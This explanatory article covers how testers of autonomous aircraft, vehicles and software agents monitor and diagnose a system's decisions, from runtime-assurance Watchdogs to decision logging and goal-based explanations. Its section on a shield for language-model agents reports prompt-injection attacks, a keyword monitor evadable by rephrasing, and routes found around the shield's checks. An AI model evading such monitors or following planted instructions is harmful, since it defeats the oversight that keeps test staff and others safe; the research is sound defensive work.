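# Showing test personnel why an autonomous system acts: white-box monitoring during live tests

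## What test staff need to know about an autonomous system's reasons

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within a task, without a person directing each one. Examples include aircraft that plan their own routes, driverless cars, many robots and software agents that carry out work on a computer. Engineers test these systems before anyone relies on them, and staff stand by to stop the test if it becomes dangerous. The staff can see what the system does but often cannot tell why. White-box monitoring gives them access to the system's internal state as it runs: what it has registered about its surroundings, what goal it is pursuing and why it ranked one action above another. Engineers disagree about how much of this information test staff need and how to provide it.

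In a 2018 briefing to NATO, the US Navy illustrated the problem with a single aircraft. At first the aircraft flies straight to a goal, and the tester need only check its action, which means checking whether it got there. Then it leaves the straight line to go round an obstacle. On a tracking display, this can look much like an aircraft that has lost its way, so the tester must now check its intent. Finally it meets several threats, and no single detour is obviously sensible. It might pass close to one threat to stay clear of another, or turn back. Any of these choices could be right or wrong, depending on what information the aircraft had about the threats and how it weighed them, so the tester must check its motivation.

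The Navy also divided testing into three eras in that briefing and listed white-box methods for assessing decisions among the things testers need. The aircraft example shows why the tester's job would change in steps. A tester can judge an action from a radar track alone, and can often infer intent from the track and a map of the obstacles. Motivation is harder to determine from outside, because two aircraft with different priorities can fly the same path one day and different paths the next.

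Test planners had long expected this kind of progression. In 2010, Tenorio presented a draft test roadmap for US unmanned systems that forecast three epochs: single systems on simple missions, then teams of systems, then, from about 2020, collaborating systems on complex missions. His epochs differ in the number of machines and the difficulty of their surroundings, whereas the Navy used one aircraft throughout and made its choice harder. Even for the single machines of the first epoch, he listed tests of "system world models", the machine's internal picture of where it is and what is around it.

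### The basic terms

The *system under test* is the vehicle, robot or software agent being tested. *Test personnel*, or test staff, run the test and can stop it. They include the test director, the range safety officer, the safety pilot of an aircraft and the safety driver at the wheel of a driverless car.

*Motivation* means the goals, beliefs and preferences that caused the system to choose an action. The word does not imply feelings. A route planner that assigns one penalty point for each minute of flight and ten for each minute within a threat's range has a preference in this sense, and an engineer can point to the line of code that contains it. A belief may be just a stored grid reference for a missile launcher.

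Such values belong to the *world model*, which Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) define in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* as the database of information available to the system's decision-making functions. It describes the machine's own condition as well as its surroundings. The paper, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit body that runs research centres for the US government, divides a decision into three stages. The system *perceives* by interpreting sensor data, *reasons* by drawing conclusions from that interpretation, and then *selects* a course of action. Sparrow and colleagues prefer "select" to "decide" because the machine also makes decisions in the earlier stages: whether a sensor reading indicates an object at all, what kind of object, and how many.

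They admit that some AI methods have no clean boundaries between the stages, which limits the scheme. A single neural network that turns camera images straight into steering commands may not contain any list of objects for a tester to read. Still, the Institute for Defense Analyses used a longer version of the division, which adds planning, learning and teamwork with humans, in the analysis behind a course on testing autonomous systems. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, opened that course in September 2019.

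*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, divides a system's decisions into setting a goal or constraint, defining the current situation, and choosing the next action. This makes goal-setting explicit, whereas the perceive-reason-select scheme leaves it in the background. A system could perceive everything correctly and act competently in pursuit of a sub-goal that nobody wanted. Porter and colleagues expect people to keep setting the higher-level goals for the foreseeable future, with machines setting sub-goals within a well-defined mission, but a tester would want to see even a sub-goal such as "take the northern outpost".

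### One wrong turn, several possible faults

Suppose the Navy's aircraft turns left on its way to the goal and flies within range of a missile launcher. The perception software may have misclassified the launcher as a parked truck and put a truck in its world model. Engineers would then examine the sensor, the classifier or its training examples.

Or perhaps the world model has the launcher in the right place, but the software calculated that its crew would need five minutes to prepare a shot when they need only one. This is an error of reasoning, which a better classifier would not fix. The repair belongs in the part of the software that predicts what other parties will do.

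The software may also have identified the launcher and predicted its readiness correctly, but turned left anyway because its priorities put saving fuel above avoiding danger. Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. Engineers have to fix this by changing the priorities, but all of these flights look the same from the ground.

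The stages do not cover every possibility. The sensor may have failed, or the world model may be accurate but lack something the decision needed. Sparrow and colleagues describe a vehicle that brakes using feedback from its wheels and would stop better on ice if it also had data on temperature or recent weather. They call such a model incomplete rather than incorrect, and they want testers to find the gap early because closing it may require an extra sensor.

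An accident can also happen when a system works as its designers intended. Tesla's driver-assistance system, as Sparrow and colleagues describe it, ignored radar returns from stationary objects because reacting to all of them would have meant frequent needless stops. The design relied on the driver to avoid stationary obstacles. Two Teslas ran into stationary fire engines while their drivers were distracted. In such a case, the designers have to reconsider the trade-off or what they expect of the driver, and looking for a bug would waste time.

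The best-known example of the problem is a fatal crash in early 2018, when a driverless car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian at night with a safety driver aboard. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not braked. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before investigators had finished, speculated about why. The software might have classified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where the pedestrian was in relation to the road. Both would be faults of perception. It might have predicted that the pedestrian would be clear of the road in time, which would be a fault of reasoning. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the response to the safety driver, because such alarms were so often false. Each explanation fits the same outward behaviour, and Sparrow and colleagues concluded that investigators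 would need the car's world model from before, during and after the crash.

Testers need both the system's world model and an accurate record of the real situation to compare it with. Porter and colleagues point out that if a system reports a tank among the trees at 1:09, a tester who cannot see those trees has to know where every tank on the range was at that minute. In their experience, testers often fail to record this well enough, particularly in trials that last for days. The model also needs translating into terms testers can understand. Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine's world model will typically be nothing like a person's, and that what counts as a correct one depends on the mission. In *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, which draws on nearly twenty years of autonomy work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, D'Amico and Young (2018) ask only that the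 machine's world view "sufficiently agree" with the operator's. How much agreement is sufficient will differ from test to test.

### Coverage and diagnosis

"White-box" is an older term from software engineering, where it means something a little different. In black-box testing, the tester judges a program only by how its outputs respond to its inputs. In white-box testing, the tester also reads the code and writes tests that aim for coverage, which means that together they run every statement and, ideally, every route through the program.

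In a footnote, Sparrow and colleagues distinguish this from what testers of autonomous systems need. They think exhaustive coverage is out of reach for advanced systems. A program with thirty independent yes-or-no branches has about a billion routes through it, and what an autonomous system does also depends on its memory, surroundings and training data. Testers cannot rely on a representative sample either, because nobody knows how often each combination of conditions will arise in use. The visibility Sparrow and colleagues ask for should let testers explain why the system behaved as it did in the cases they ran, and so judge what it would do in cases they will never run.

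Porter and colleagues make the same point with two landmines. One explodes under pressure, and the other combines data from several kinds of sensor to identify its target. Both make the same decision, and a tester would want to measure how well each distinguishes valid targets from invalid ones. But engineers understand exactly what sets off the pressure mine, so they can infer its performance across many conditions without measuring it in each. They would have to take far more measurements of the other mine unless they could learn how it reaches its decision.

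Porter and colleagues report that military instructors ask tactics students to explain questionable decisions, because the reasons are a better guide than the decisions to how the students will do in other situations. The comparison with testing an autonomous system is useful but limited. A tester has much less basis for judging a machine's explanation than an instructor, who has a lot in common with the student and some idea of when an answer is an excuse.

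The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists black-box components as a difficulty because they lead to unknown performance in scenarios nobody has tested. Its methods include "cognitive instrumentation", the Department's term for sensors, logs and displays that expose a system's perception, reasoning and planning. D'Amico and Young expressed the need more bluntly in 2018, pairing "Black & White Box Capabilities" with "What happened & why did it happen".

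### Explanations during a test and after it

A *live explanation* reaches test staff while the system is still acting. For example, as an aircraft banks left, a screen shows that the aircraft has registered a launcher and is treating it as unready for the next five minutes. A range safety officer who knows that the launcher is ready can end the run. A *recording* may contain the same values, but staff don't read them until the next morning. That delay matters little to the engineer who has to repair the software, but by then the safety officer can no longer stop the run.

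A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a decision produced by a method that took no part in making it. For example, a separate program might replay the flight with the launcher's radar return removed, find that the aircraft no longer turns, and report that the launcher caused the turn. The report may well be right, but it is a conclusion about the decision, whereas the recording holds values that the decision used. This difference does not depend on how soon staff see either one, so an explanation that appears on the screen half a second after the turn is still post-hoc.

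Some post-hoc methods also need access to a system's internals. Sparrow and colleagues describe techniques that can sometimes work back from a trained network's parameters to an account that people can understand. Testers cannot use these techniques if the manufacturer withholds the network's internal layout or numerical weights. Porter and colleagues say that commercial secrecy has already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers.

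"Transparency" has two meanings in this literature. Sparrow and colleagues use a definition from research on human operators, in which transparency is how well an interface helps an operator understand a system's intent, plans and reasoning. Porter and colleagues define it as knowing the causal relationship between the information a system receives and what it does, which a tester could learn from written documents without a live display. They distinguish transparency from *explainability*, a system's ability to explain its own decisions. They think transparency could in theory be enough for an evaluation, but they recommend that the Pentagon pursue explainability as well.

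### Four views of what testers need

Some engineers would limit what the system can do without examining its reasons, relying on a separate, simpler monitor that takes control when the system is about to leave safe limits. Others want designers to build the system so that it records its perceptions, options and choices as it operates. Researchers in explainable AI propose generating an account of each decision, such as a map of the parts of an image that mattered most, a replay, or a statement of reasons in words. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks propose reading the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes an input, to infer what the system has detected or is about to do.

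A test team can combine these approaches, and the Department of Defense's guidebook lists both independent monitors and cognitive instrumentation. But money, computing power and staff attention are limited, and whether to use them for explanations depends on three questions.

Test staff need to know whether an explanation gives the real cause of the system's action. If the screen shows an obstacle as the reason for a left turn when the true cause was a misread radar return, the engineers will repair the wrong processing stage, and may do so more confidently than if they had seen no explanation.

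Another question is whether the explanation helps staff in time. Sparrow and colleagues warn that extra information can overload an operator, and that people are poor at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do. Safety drivers spend much of their day in that situation.

A system's reasons for acting in a test may also not hold outside it. Porter and colleagues fear that developers will tune a system to the measures testers use to judge it, so that the best performer in the test is not the best at the mission. A log of decisions from a system tuned this way could be completely accurate and still describe priorities that suit only the test range.

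## The case for limiting behaviour without explaining it

A range safety officer has to keep a test aircraft inside the range and away from people and other aircraft. This requires the aircraft's position, speed and heading and a map of the limits. The reason the aircraft chose its course doesn't affect whether it will cross those limits. Engineers who favour limiting behaviour therefore argue that if a separate device can always bring the aircraft back in time, the test is safe whether the autonomy software is sound, badly trained or broken, and nobody has to determine its condition before the flight.

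The device can also be much simpler than the software it guards. An engineer can quite thoroughly check a routine that flies a level circle, even if nobody can verify a planner that weighs threats, fuel and time against one another. The approach also works when a manufacturer keeps its software secret.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes runtime monitoring as observing a running system to check whether it meets specifications set in advance. In *runtime assurance*, the monitor can also take control away from the system.

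### The switching rule

Engineers first define a safe set of states, S. A state might consist of the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and S might contain every state inside the fence and below a certain speed. An aircraft can be in S and still be about to leave it, for example if it is flying straight at the fence from one metre away. Engineers therefore also define a smaller recoverable set, R, which contains only the states from which a simple backup controller can keep the aircraft in S from then on.

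Many times a minute, the monitor takes the current state x and the autonomy's latest command a. It predicts every state the aircraft could enter before the monitor's next chance to hand over control, Δ seconds later. If all of them lie in R, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command b instead:

> command = a, if Reach(x, a, Δ) ⊆ R
>
> command = b, otherwise

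Here Reach(x, a, Δ) stands for the predicted states, and ⊆ means that all of them lie within R.

Suppose a small aircraft flies straight at a fence at 20 metres per second, and the backup controller's only manoeuvre is a level turn at 30 degrees of bank. The turn's radius is the speed squared divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle, which comes to about 71 metres. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft travels 20 metres between checks. The monitor must hand over control if a check finds the aircraft less than 91 metres from the fence, and earlier in practice, to allow for wind, position errors and the time needed to roll into the turn.

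An aircraft that starts in R stays there as long as the monitor passes commands on, because the monitor passes on only those that keep it in R. When the monitor hands over to the backup controller, the aircraft is therefore still in R, where the backup can keep it safe. The great strength of this argument is that it makes no reference to the autonomy's goals or beliefs. The guarantee does require an accurate position, a prediction that leaves out no possible state, a backup that works and a set S that covers everything staff want to prevent.

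### TACE and its Watchdog

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a system of this general kind for test ranges, called Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE). The Pentagon office that oversees the ranges funded it. TACE's onboard program, the Watchdog, compares the aircraft's telemetry with limits that staff have entered.

*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes trials at Edwards Air Force Base in California in which four kinds of event triggered the Watchdog: crossing a geographical boundary, coming too close to another aircraft, exceeding one of the aircraft's own limits, such as its maximum bank angle, and losing the radio link. Once triggered, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomy software and sends its own commands to the autopilot, the lower-level software that steers the aircraft.

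The test director chooses the limits and the response to each violation before the flight. According to *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015), the director or the range safety officer can also change the limits during the flight. Typically, the aircraft responds to a violation by circling at a set point while the director decides whether to resume the run, repeat it or move on. A pilot on the ground can still take over through the aircraft's own control link.

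Lutz and colleagues describe TACE's Watchdog as acting when it detects a violation, whereas the textbook rule above acts when one is forecast. If staff entered the real fence as the limit in the earlier example, the aircraft could be 20 metres past it before the Watchdog detected the violation, and would need another 71 metres to turn. Staff therefore have to set the limit well short of the real danger.

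Because the Watchdog is on board, it can act without waiting for a person to react or for a message from the ground. At Edwards, the team ran it on a separate processor from the autonomy software so a crash in one would not disable the other. Its check on distance from other aircraft still needs the radio link, which carries their positions.

The ground station shows the aircraft's telemetry, the status of each limit, whether the Watchdog or the autonomy is in control, and how far the response to a violation has progressed. It also collects black-box data, a record of what the aircraft did. From this display a safety officer can tell that the Watchdog took over because two aircraft came too close. Lutz and colleagues list nothing that shows what the autonomy had registered or what it was trying to do.

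The first live trials took place at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. The team flew a small drone through scenarios designed to make its autonomy software break limits, and mixed real vehicles with simulated ones that only the drone's software could detect. Scheidt and colleagues report that the Watchdog prevented actions that staff had defined as unsafe. At Edwards the team flew ten scenarios of increasing difficulty with a hand-launched aircraft called the Lynx. In one, two Lynxes searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it and sent its position to the other, the second aircraft flew over to help and came too close. Both stopped their pursuit and flew to separate waiting points, as the test director had specified.

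These are the developers' own accounts of their product. Neither paper reports how many violations the Watchdog missed or how many times it took over without cause, so the trials show that the mechanism works on small drones in scripted scenarios but not how often it fails. Other users still found it worth adopting. The Navy's Atlantic Test Range wanted only the boundary check, as a ground-based aid for operators moving drones along a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace. By 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *Johns Hopkins APL Develops Safety Verification Tool for Autonomous Vehicles*, TACE was a runtime-assurance check for the Air Force's Autonomy Prime programme.

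### Finding the limits of performance without opening the software

A Watchdog reduces the harm a failure can do, but a range can fly very few scenarios, and staff still have to choose them. The same laboratory's Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) uses simulation to make that choice. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues built it to look for *performance boundaries*, where a small change in the scenario produces a large change in the result (*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, 2017). Testers learn little from a live run far from any boundary, since they can already predict the result.

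Their example is a simulated underwater vehicle that must cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side, lie in between. RAPT can vary six numbers, the east and north positions of each obstacle. Each run produces two pass/fail scores, one for reaching the goal and one for reaching the recovery point.

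RAPT runs some of these scenarios and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which estimates the score of a scenario nobody has run and how uncertain that estimate is. It then simulates more scenarios, favouring places where the estimated score changes steeply or is still very uncertain. It uses both criteria because steepness alone would keep leading it back to boundaries it had already found, while uncertainty alone would spread the runs evenly over the whole space. Afterwards a clustering program groups the results by outcome and picks out neighbouring scenarios that ended differently. Testers might learn, for instance, that moving one obstacle fifty metres east leaves the vehicle stranded.

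The vehicle in this example turned for home whenever it estimated that the remaining distance was more than its battery charge could cover. A tester who could read that rule would understand why the boundaries lay where they did, but RAPT finds the boundaries without the rule. Mullins and colleagues chose to model how well the vehicle performs instead of how it decides, because methods that prove properties of the software need a complete model of it, which manufacturers of proprietary systems seldom provide. But testers then learn only about the conditions they thought to vary, and the findings hold only as far as the simulator resembles the sea.

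*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a study of the algorithms behind RAPT, reports that naval test facilities used RAPT to find conditions that trigger faults in the safety behaviour of underwater vehicles. Engineers then took field tests developed with the tool and ran them on real hardware at the Navy's facility in Keyport, Washington.

A third tool works partly inside the system. Autonomy software usually consists of many modules that pass messages to one another. A tester can often crash a module by feeding it bad data directly, but doesn't know whether such data could ever reach it in use. *Robustness Inside Out Testing* describes a method, RIOT, that works outwards from the crash in four steps. Testers first make a single module fail, then generalise from the input that caused the failure to the wider class of inputs that would also cause it. Next, they use *permeability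 analysis* to check whether the modules upstream would let such an input through or filter it out. In the last step, *activation*, they look for an input at the system's external interface that triggers the fault.

Suppose a route planner crashes when it receives a negative distance. If the module that processes the sonar data always discards negative values, the fault can wait. If a certain echo causes that module to pass on a negative value, the fault is urgent, and engineers know which modules to repair. To trace a fault this way, testers using RIOT need access to the connections between modules, but not to the developer's internal functions, which the Navy assumed developers would not supply. RIOT therefore comes closer to a diagnosis than RAPT does, but it looks for modules that break on bad inputs, so a planner that handles every input smoothly and has the wrong priorities would pass.

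Ellis and colleagues judge that black-box techniques are often better for assuring a whole system, while white-box techniques suit its components. This favours limiting behaviour in a live test, because staff are dealing with the whole system.

Working engineers seem to have relied on fairly simple checks too. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners how they monitored autonomous components in operation, and 34 answered. The most common method was watching whether variables stayed within set ranges (29 per cent), followed by checking requirements (21 per cent) and checking that an action had its intended effect (16 per cent). Respondents could choose several methods, so these figures may be shares of all choices rather than of people. When a component misbehaved, the most common response was to notify a human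 operator.

The survey is a weak guide to current practice because the researchers collected the answers between April and June 2019. Only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning, and most relied on rules, planning software or statistical methods. A range check on a rule-based component may involve an internal variable that an engineer can interpret, such as estimated battery life, so the popularity of range checks doesn't show that these teams ignored the internal workings of their systems.

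### From aircraft to software agents

It is easy to define where an aircraft may fly. Limits are harder to define for an agent built on a language model, a program that generates text. Such an agent acts by calling software tools to send a record, book a flight or amend a form, and a sequence of calls can be harmful even if each call is harmless. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor could enforce limits of this kind without access to the model.

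In one of their scenarios, an agent that arranges medical evacuations obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft over. Each step is permissible by itself, but the free text of the manifest now mentions ammunition, which an aircraft under a medical emblem may not carry.

The researchers placed a "shield" between the agent and its tools. One monitor checks where aircraft and records may go, another checks the order and timing of approvals, and a third checks what the text of a record describes. The shield first applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world, and carries it out only if the monitors find no violation in the result. It also keeps track of earlier calls, so it can catch the ammunition flight at the moment of crossing.

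In each of two military settings, the researchers ran nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences. Without a shield, all the attacks succeeded. Any single monitor let 78 per cent through, and the best pair let through a third. All three monitors together stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate sequence, provided that the shield also blocked calls flagged only as suspicious. A simpler guard that checked each call separately missed two thirds of the attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate sequences. The researchers then generated 400 randomised scenarios per setting, and the full shield again made no errors. Each check took about five millionths of a second.

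They also measured how the shield affected mission success. A scripted planner with no information about the rules had to deliver casualty records in 400 simulated episodes. Without the shield, it delivered every record but broke the rules in 77 per cent of episodes. With the shield, it broke no rules and delivered 85 per cent of the records. In the remaining episodes, the shield correctly prevented delivery because the planner could not reach any facility that the rules allowed.

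There is much less evidence from an actual language model. The researchers tested a small one, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, for twelve episodes per condition. When they planted a malicious instruction, the model reached the forbidden state in six of twelve unshielded episodes and in none of the shielded ones. Without a planted instruction, the shield still refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode, which is a lot of interference with an agent that rarely broke a rule.

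Kekatos and colleagues wrote both the rules and the attacks, and they acknowledge that this makes the result look better. The text monitor was a fixed list of keywords that an attacker could avoid by rephrasing. When the team probed the shield itself, they found ways to reach a forbidden result without passing its checks, and had to close them. The switching rule has the same weakness in any setting because it protects only against actions that pass through the monitor.

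### What a tripped limit leaves unexplained

Suppose the encounter between the two Lynxes had not been scripted and the Watchdog reported that they had come too close. The approaching aircraft may have had an outdated position for the other one, wrongly predicted that the other would move away, or ranked reaching the target above keeping its distance. The Watchdog would respond the same way in each case, and engineers could not tell from its report whether to repair perception, reasoning or priorities.

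A more detailed report doesn't necessarily show why the agent acted. The shield built by Kekatos and colleagues names the rule behind every refusal, so an operator can learn that it stopped a flight because of its cargo and marking. This explains the shield's decision, but the refusal would read the same whether the agent had overlooked the ammunition or followed an instruction that someone planted in a message. Monitors based on a neural network's activations are meant to get closer to the cause, but they lack the independence from the system's internals that makes the switching rule attractive.

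Uneventful runs are even harder to interpret. An aircraft that mistakes a missile launcher for a parked truck may happen to fly round it to save fuel. It crosses no limit, so the monitor records nothing, and the fault carries over into the next test or into service. This hardly affects the safety of that day's flight, but it matters a great deal to whoever must decide whether the aircraft is fit to use. The case for limiting behaviour without explaining it is much weaker when the test must inform that decision.

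Defenders can reply that diagnosis can wait until after the test. Once the Watchdog has sent the aircraft to circle at a safe point, nobody needs to know the cause within seconds. Engineers can study the recordings the next day, compare them with simulations and request a repeat run with one condition changed. Scheidt and colleagues designed TACE to capture data during the flight for later analysis of what the autonomy did and why.

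The reply is right about timing, but it assumes that the recordings contain the cause. A perfect record of the Lynx's track would not show where its software had placed the other aircraft. Scheidt and colleagues said in 2015 that comparing outcomes after a test was already possible, but that root-cause analysis was "still under development" and a significant challenge. They planned to add a white-box monitor that year so that range staff could follow the "underlying motivation" of the system's decisions during a test. In 2018 Lutz and colleagues still described white-box testing as something to explore in a later phase, starting with what data it would require.

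## The case for building the system to record its own decisions

A white-box monitor can show only the data a system makes available, and much of that data exists for a fraction of a second inside the running program. Unless someone has arranged to save an aircraft's estimate of when a launcher will be ready to fire, engineers may be unable to recover it after the flight. Some engineers therefore want designers to build recording into the system from the start.

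Sparrow and colleagues reached this position in 2018 by considering the limits of black-box testing. Testers of ordinary equipment measure performance at well-chosen points and estimate the rest statistically, which works when performance changes gradually between those points. But an advanced autonomous system can respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs, so success at both ends of a range gives little assurance about the middle. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that mission scores and black-box tests alone cannot establish that a system's decisions are dependable, so testers also need to see how the decision software works.

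The military fields weapons that contain explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic accident below one in a million or one in ten million. Testing alone could not show this, because testers would need about three million trials without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. Sparrow and colleagues want engineers to argue for the dependability of a machine's decisions in the same way, using all the evidence they have about how it works. They make an exception for simple devices such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold and for which ordinary tests work well.

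Their other reason for wanting access is repair. Some shortfalls have a straightforward fix, some can be reduced only by making something else worse, and some have no remedy. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a Doppler radar, which detects movement from the change in frequency of the returning signal. If it misses fast vehicles, something is wrong with the implementation and engineers can correct it. Slow vehicles are harder to detect because wind can produce similar returns. Raising the detection threshold would remove false alarms but also lose some real targets. A parked vehicle may look identical to its background, and no available design may be able to detect it. Radar engineers know in advance which of these problems are hard. Most autonomous systems have no comparable theory, so a tester who sees only a missed target can't tell whether to ask for a repair, a different compromise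 or nothing.

### What to log for each kind of fault

An aircraft that flies too close to a launcher may have misidentified it, misjudged its readiness or given safety too low a priority. Testers need different records to tell these faults apart.

Sparrow and colleagues would record the sensor data that reaches the perception software and the changes that follow in the world model, so that engineers can distinguish flawed perception from poor reasoning. If the radar data clearly indicates a launcher but the software adds a truck to the world model, perception is at fault. If it adds a launcher in the right place, engineers should look for the fault in a later stage. The entries must be in terms people can read, such as "a dog, 12 metres away, bearing 117 degrees". They also need time stamps, since a correct entry that arrives two seconds late can cause the same accident as a wrong one.

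Testers compare these entries with the true situation, but they also need the designers' specification of what the perception software should produce from the data it received. For example, a launcher behind a hill should be missing from the world model because the sensor could not detect it. Without the specification, a tester might blame the classifier for failing to identify it.

Testers next need to distinguish poor reasoning from a bad choice, which requires a record of what the system had concluded when it chose, including forecasts such as "launcher ready in five minutes". If the conclusions behind a bad action were right, the fault was in how the system chose among its options. A log of the options it considered, the score of each and the priorities behind the scores also helps.

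However, an error can matter more at some stages than at others. A twenty-metre error in a launcher's position may not affect the choice of route but may ruin an attempt to photograph the launcher. Sparrow and colleagues therefore expect diagnosis to take several steps. Testers first find out which errors harm the next module, then check whether the module before it produces them. If it does, they determine whether the code is faulty or correctly implements an unsuitable method.

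Testers can detect an incorrect world model by comparing the log's entries with the facts. An incomplete one is harder to detect, because the log cannot contain a quantity that the system never measured, so testers need an independent record of conditions, for example from a weather station on the range. The model may also hold the right kind of information in too little detail. Sparrow and colleagues point out that information that it has rained in the past week is less useful to a vehicle than information that it has been raining for half an hour. Testers may have to experiment to tell these cases apart, perhaps by giving the vehicle more detailed weather data in a simulator and checking whether it brakes better.

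Logs from a test run are least useful for telling whether a failure came from a bad algorithm or bad training data. To determine that, engineers need the training examples, their labels, a record of how the developer selected them and the exact version of the trained model. If every picture labelled "cat" in the training set shows a house cat or a tiger, the classifier will probably do badly on cougars, even though its code has no bug.

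Rare objects make the problem worse. Developers who have only a few pictures of a launcher often repeat them until they balance the pictures without one. The classifier may then learn peculiarities of those few pictures, such as the colour of the ground. Testing it on pictures held back from training may not reveal this, because they look much the same. Sparrow and colleagues suggest trying different algorithms and ways of sampling the examples, but testers cannot do this without access to the data.

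When a person works with the system, the record has to include that person. An operator may miss a threat because the radar failed to detect it, or because the software misclassified it or decided that no warning was needed. The software may also have displayed the warning badly, or the operator may have overlooked a clear one. A log that ends when the software issues its warning cannot distinguish between the last two cases.

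### Cognitive instrumentation

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) defines cognitive instrumentation as any measurement of the internal states of the software that makes a system autonomous. The paper compares this to measuring temperature, pressure or torque inside an engine. Engineers can use the instruments only during testing or keep them in the finished system to monitor behaviour they could not otherwise assure.

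Haugh and colleagues acknowledge that measurements don't amount to an explanation. A complete record of a neural network would include the weights in its seventeenth layer, but an engineer wants to know which features it uses to recognise cats, such as their ears and colouring. The complete record is too complex to understand, while a small selection may leave out the cause. Someone therefore has to find the smallest set of measurements that is enough for each purpose. An engineer looking for a bug needs different information from a commander who wants to know the conditions in which the system becomes unreliable.

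The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook turns the idea into tasks for a test programme. Developers embed tools that record data in real time, including sensor readings, the system's representation of its surroundings and the path to each decision. Analysts build displays of this internal state that highlight where the system is uncertain. Testers then vary the scenario and watch how the internal processing responds. This is meant to let them trace poor performance to perception, reasoning, decision-making or a sensor fault.

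The guidebook also lists four drawbacks of instrumentation. It makes testing more complex and requires specialist tools and skills. It can produce more data than staff can handle. Designing and integrating it takes expensive engineering work. It may still fail to make a system understandable, particularly one with AI components, so testers may also need explainable-AI tools.

The guidebook's list of tools says that "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation and refers readers to a survey of explainable AI. It names three tools for automated searches for performance boundaries, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. Its account of cognitive instrumentation describes no trial in which logs helped testers find a fault sooner or more accurately. The case for the method still rests largely on reasoning about how it should help diagnose faults, seven years after the Institute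 for Defense Analyses set out that reasoning.

### Recording from the start

Porter and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the Pentagon make a "built-in infrastructure for recording data" a formal requirement for virtually all autonomous and AI-enabled systems. They want the machine to record its own data because people cannot do it adequately. Test staff don't have time to write down every condition, and they would describe some situations the same way even though the machine's inputs differed. For example, two runs past the same clearing may look identical to an observer even though a change in the light gives the camera quite different input. If the vehicle stops on only one of those runs, its behaviour will seem random. An engineer with the exact inputs can replay both runs and look for the difference.

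The system should record at least its inputs and outputs. Porter and colleagues would also record the results of intermediate stages, so that engineers can work backwards from a poor action, changing the recorded values at one stage after another to find where the error begins.

They want testers to examine successes as well as failures, since results don't always reflect how soundly the system makes decisions. A developer who doesn't know the cause of a rare failure may simply add training data, which may not fix the failure and may disrupt behaviour that was previously reliable.

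Built-in recording also lets evaluators study decisions that the system did not act on. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous fighter that the military has approved only for reconnaissance. On each flight, the aircraft records when it would have carried out an electronic attack, but does not attack. Evaluators study these records before letting it attack with human approval. An outside observer could not run this test, because a radar track doesn't show actions the aircraft didn't take. The records can show whether the first attack would have been sensible, but because that attack would have changed the situation, the rest of the flight can't show how the aircraft would have handled the consequences.

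Under the proposal, the programme has to fit a recorder to the vehicle and collect, transmit and store the data securely for the life of the system. An enemy who read the logs might work out how the system makes decisions, and altering them might corrupt its future training or evaluation. The instruments can also feed artificial data into the system for training exercises, which Porter and colleagues admit gives an attacker another way in.

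### Answering "why?" from goals and beliefs

A program's reasons are easiest to record when it already works with goals and beliefs. One such program is the *belief-desire-intention agent*, or BDI agent, whose designers write its beliefs, its goals and the plans it can adopt to reach them as separate items. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, such an agent typically keeps a log of its past mental states and actions. When someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals from the log.

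*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) sets out exact rules for the selection. The designers' plans form a tree with the agent's main goal at the top. At some points in the tree the agent must carry out every branch below, and at others it chooses one. Each option may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. The explanation combines this tree with a *trace* (the sequence of actions the agent took) and a record of which conditions held when the agent reached each choice.

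In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card. It can get better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or pay for good coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It also had money and could have borrowed a card, but Ann was out.

Someone then asks why it fetched its own card. The algorithm moves up the tree from that action and collects the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the options that were available but not taken. The result has six parts:

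- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a borrowed one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

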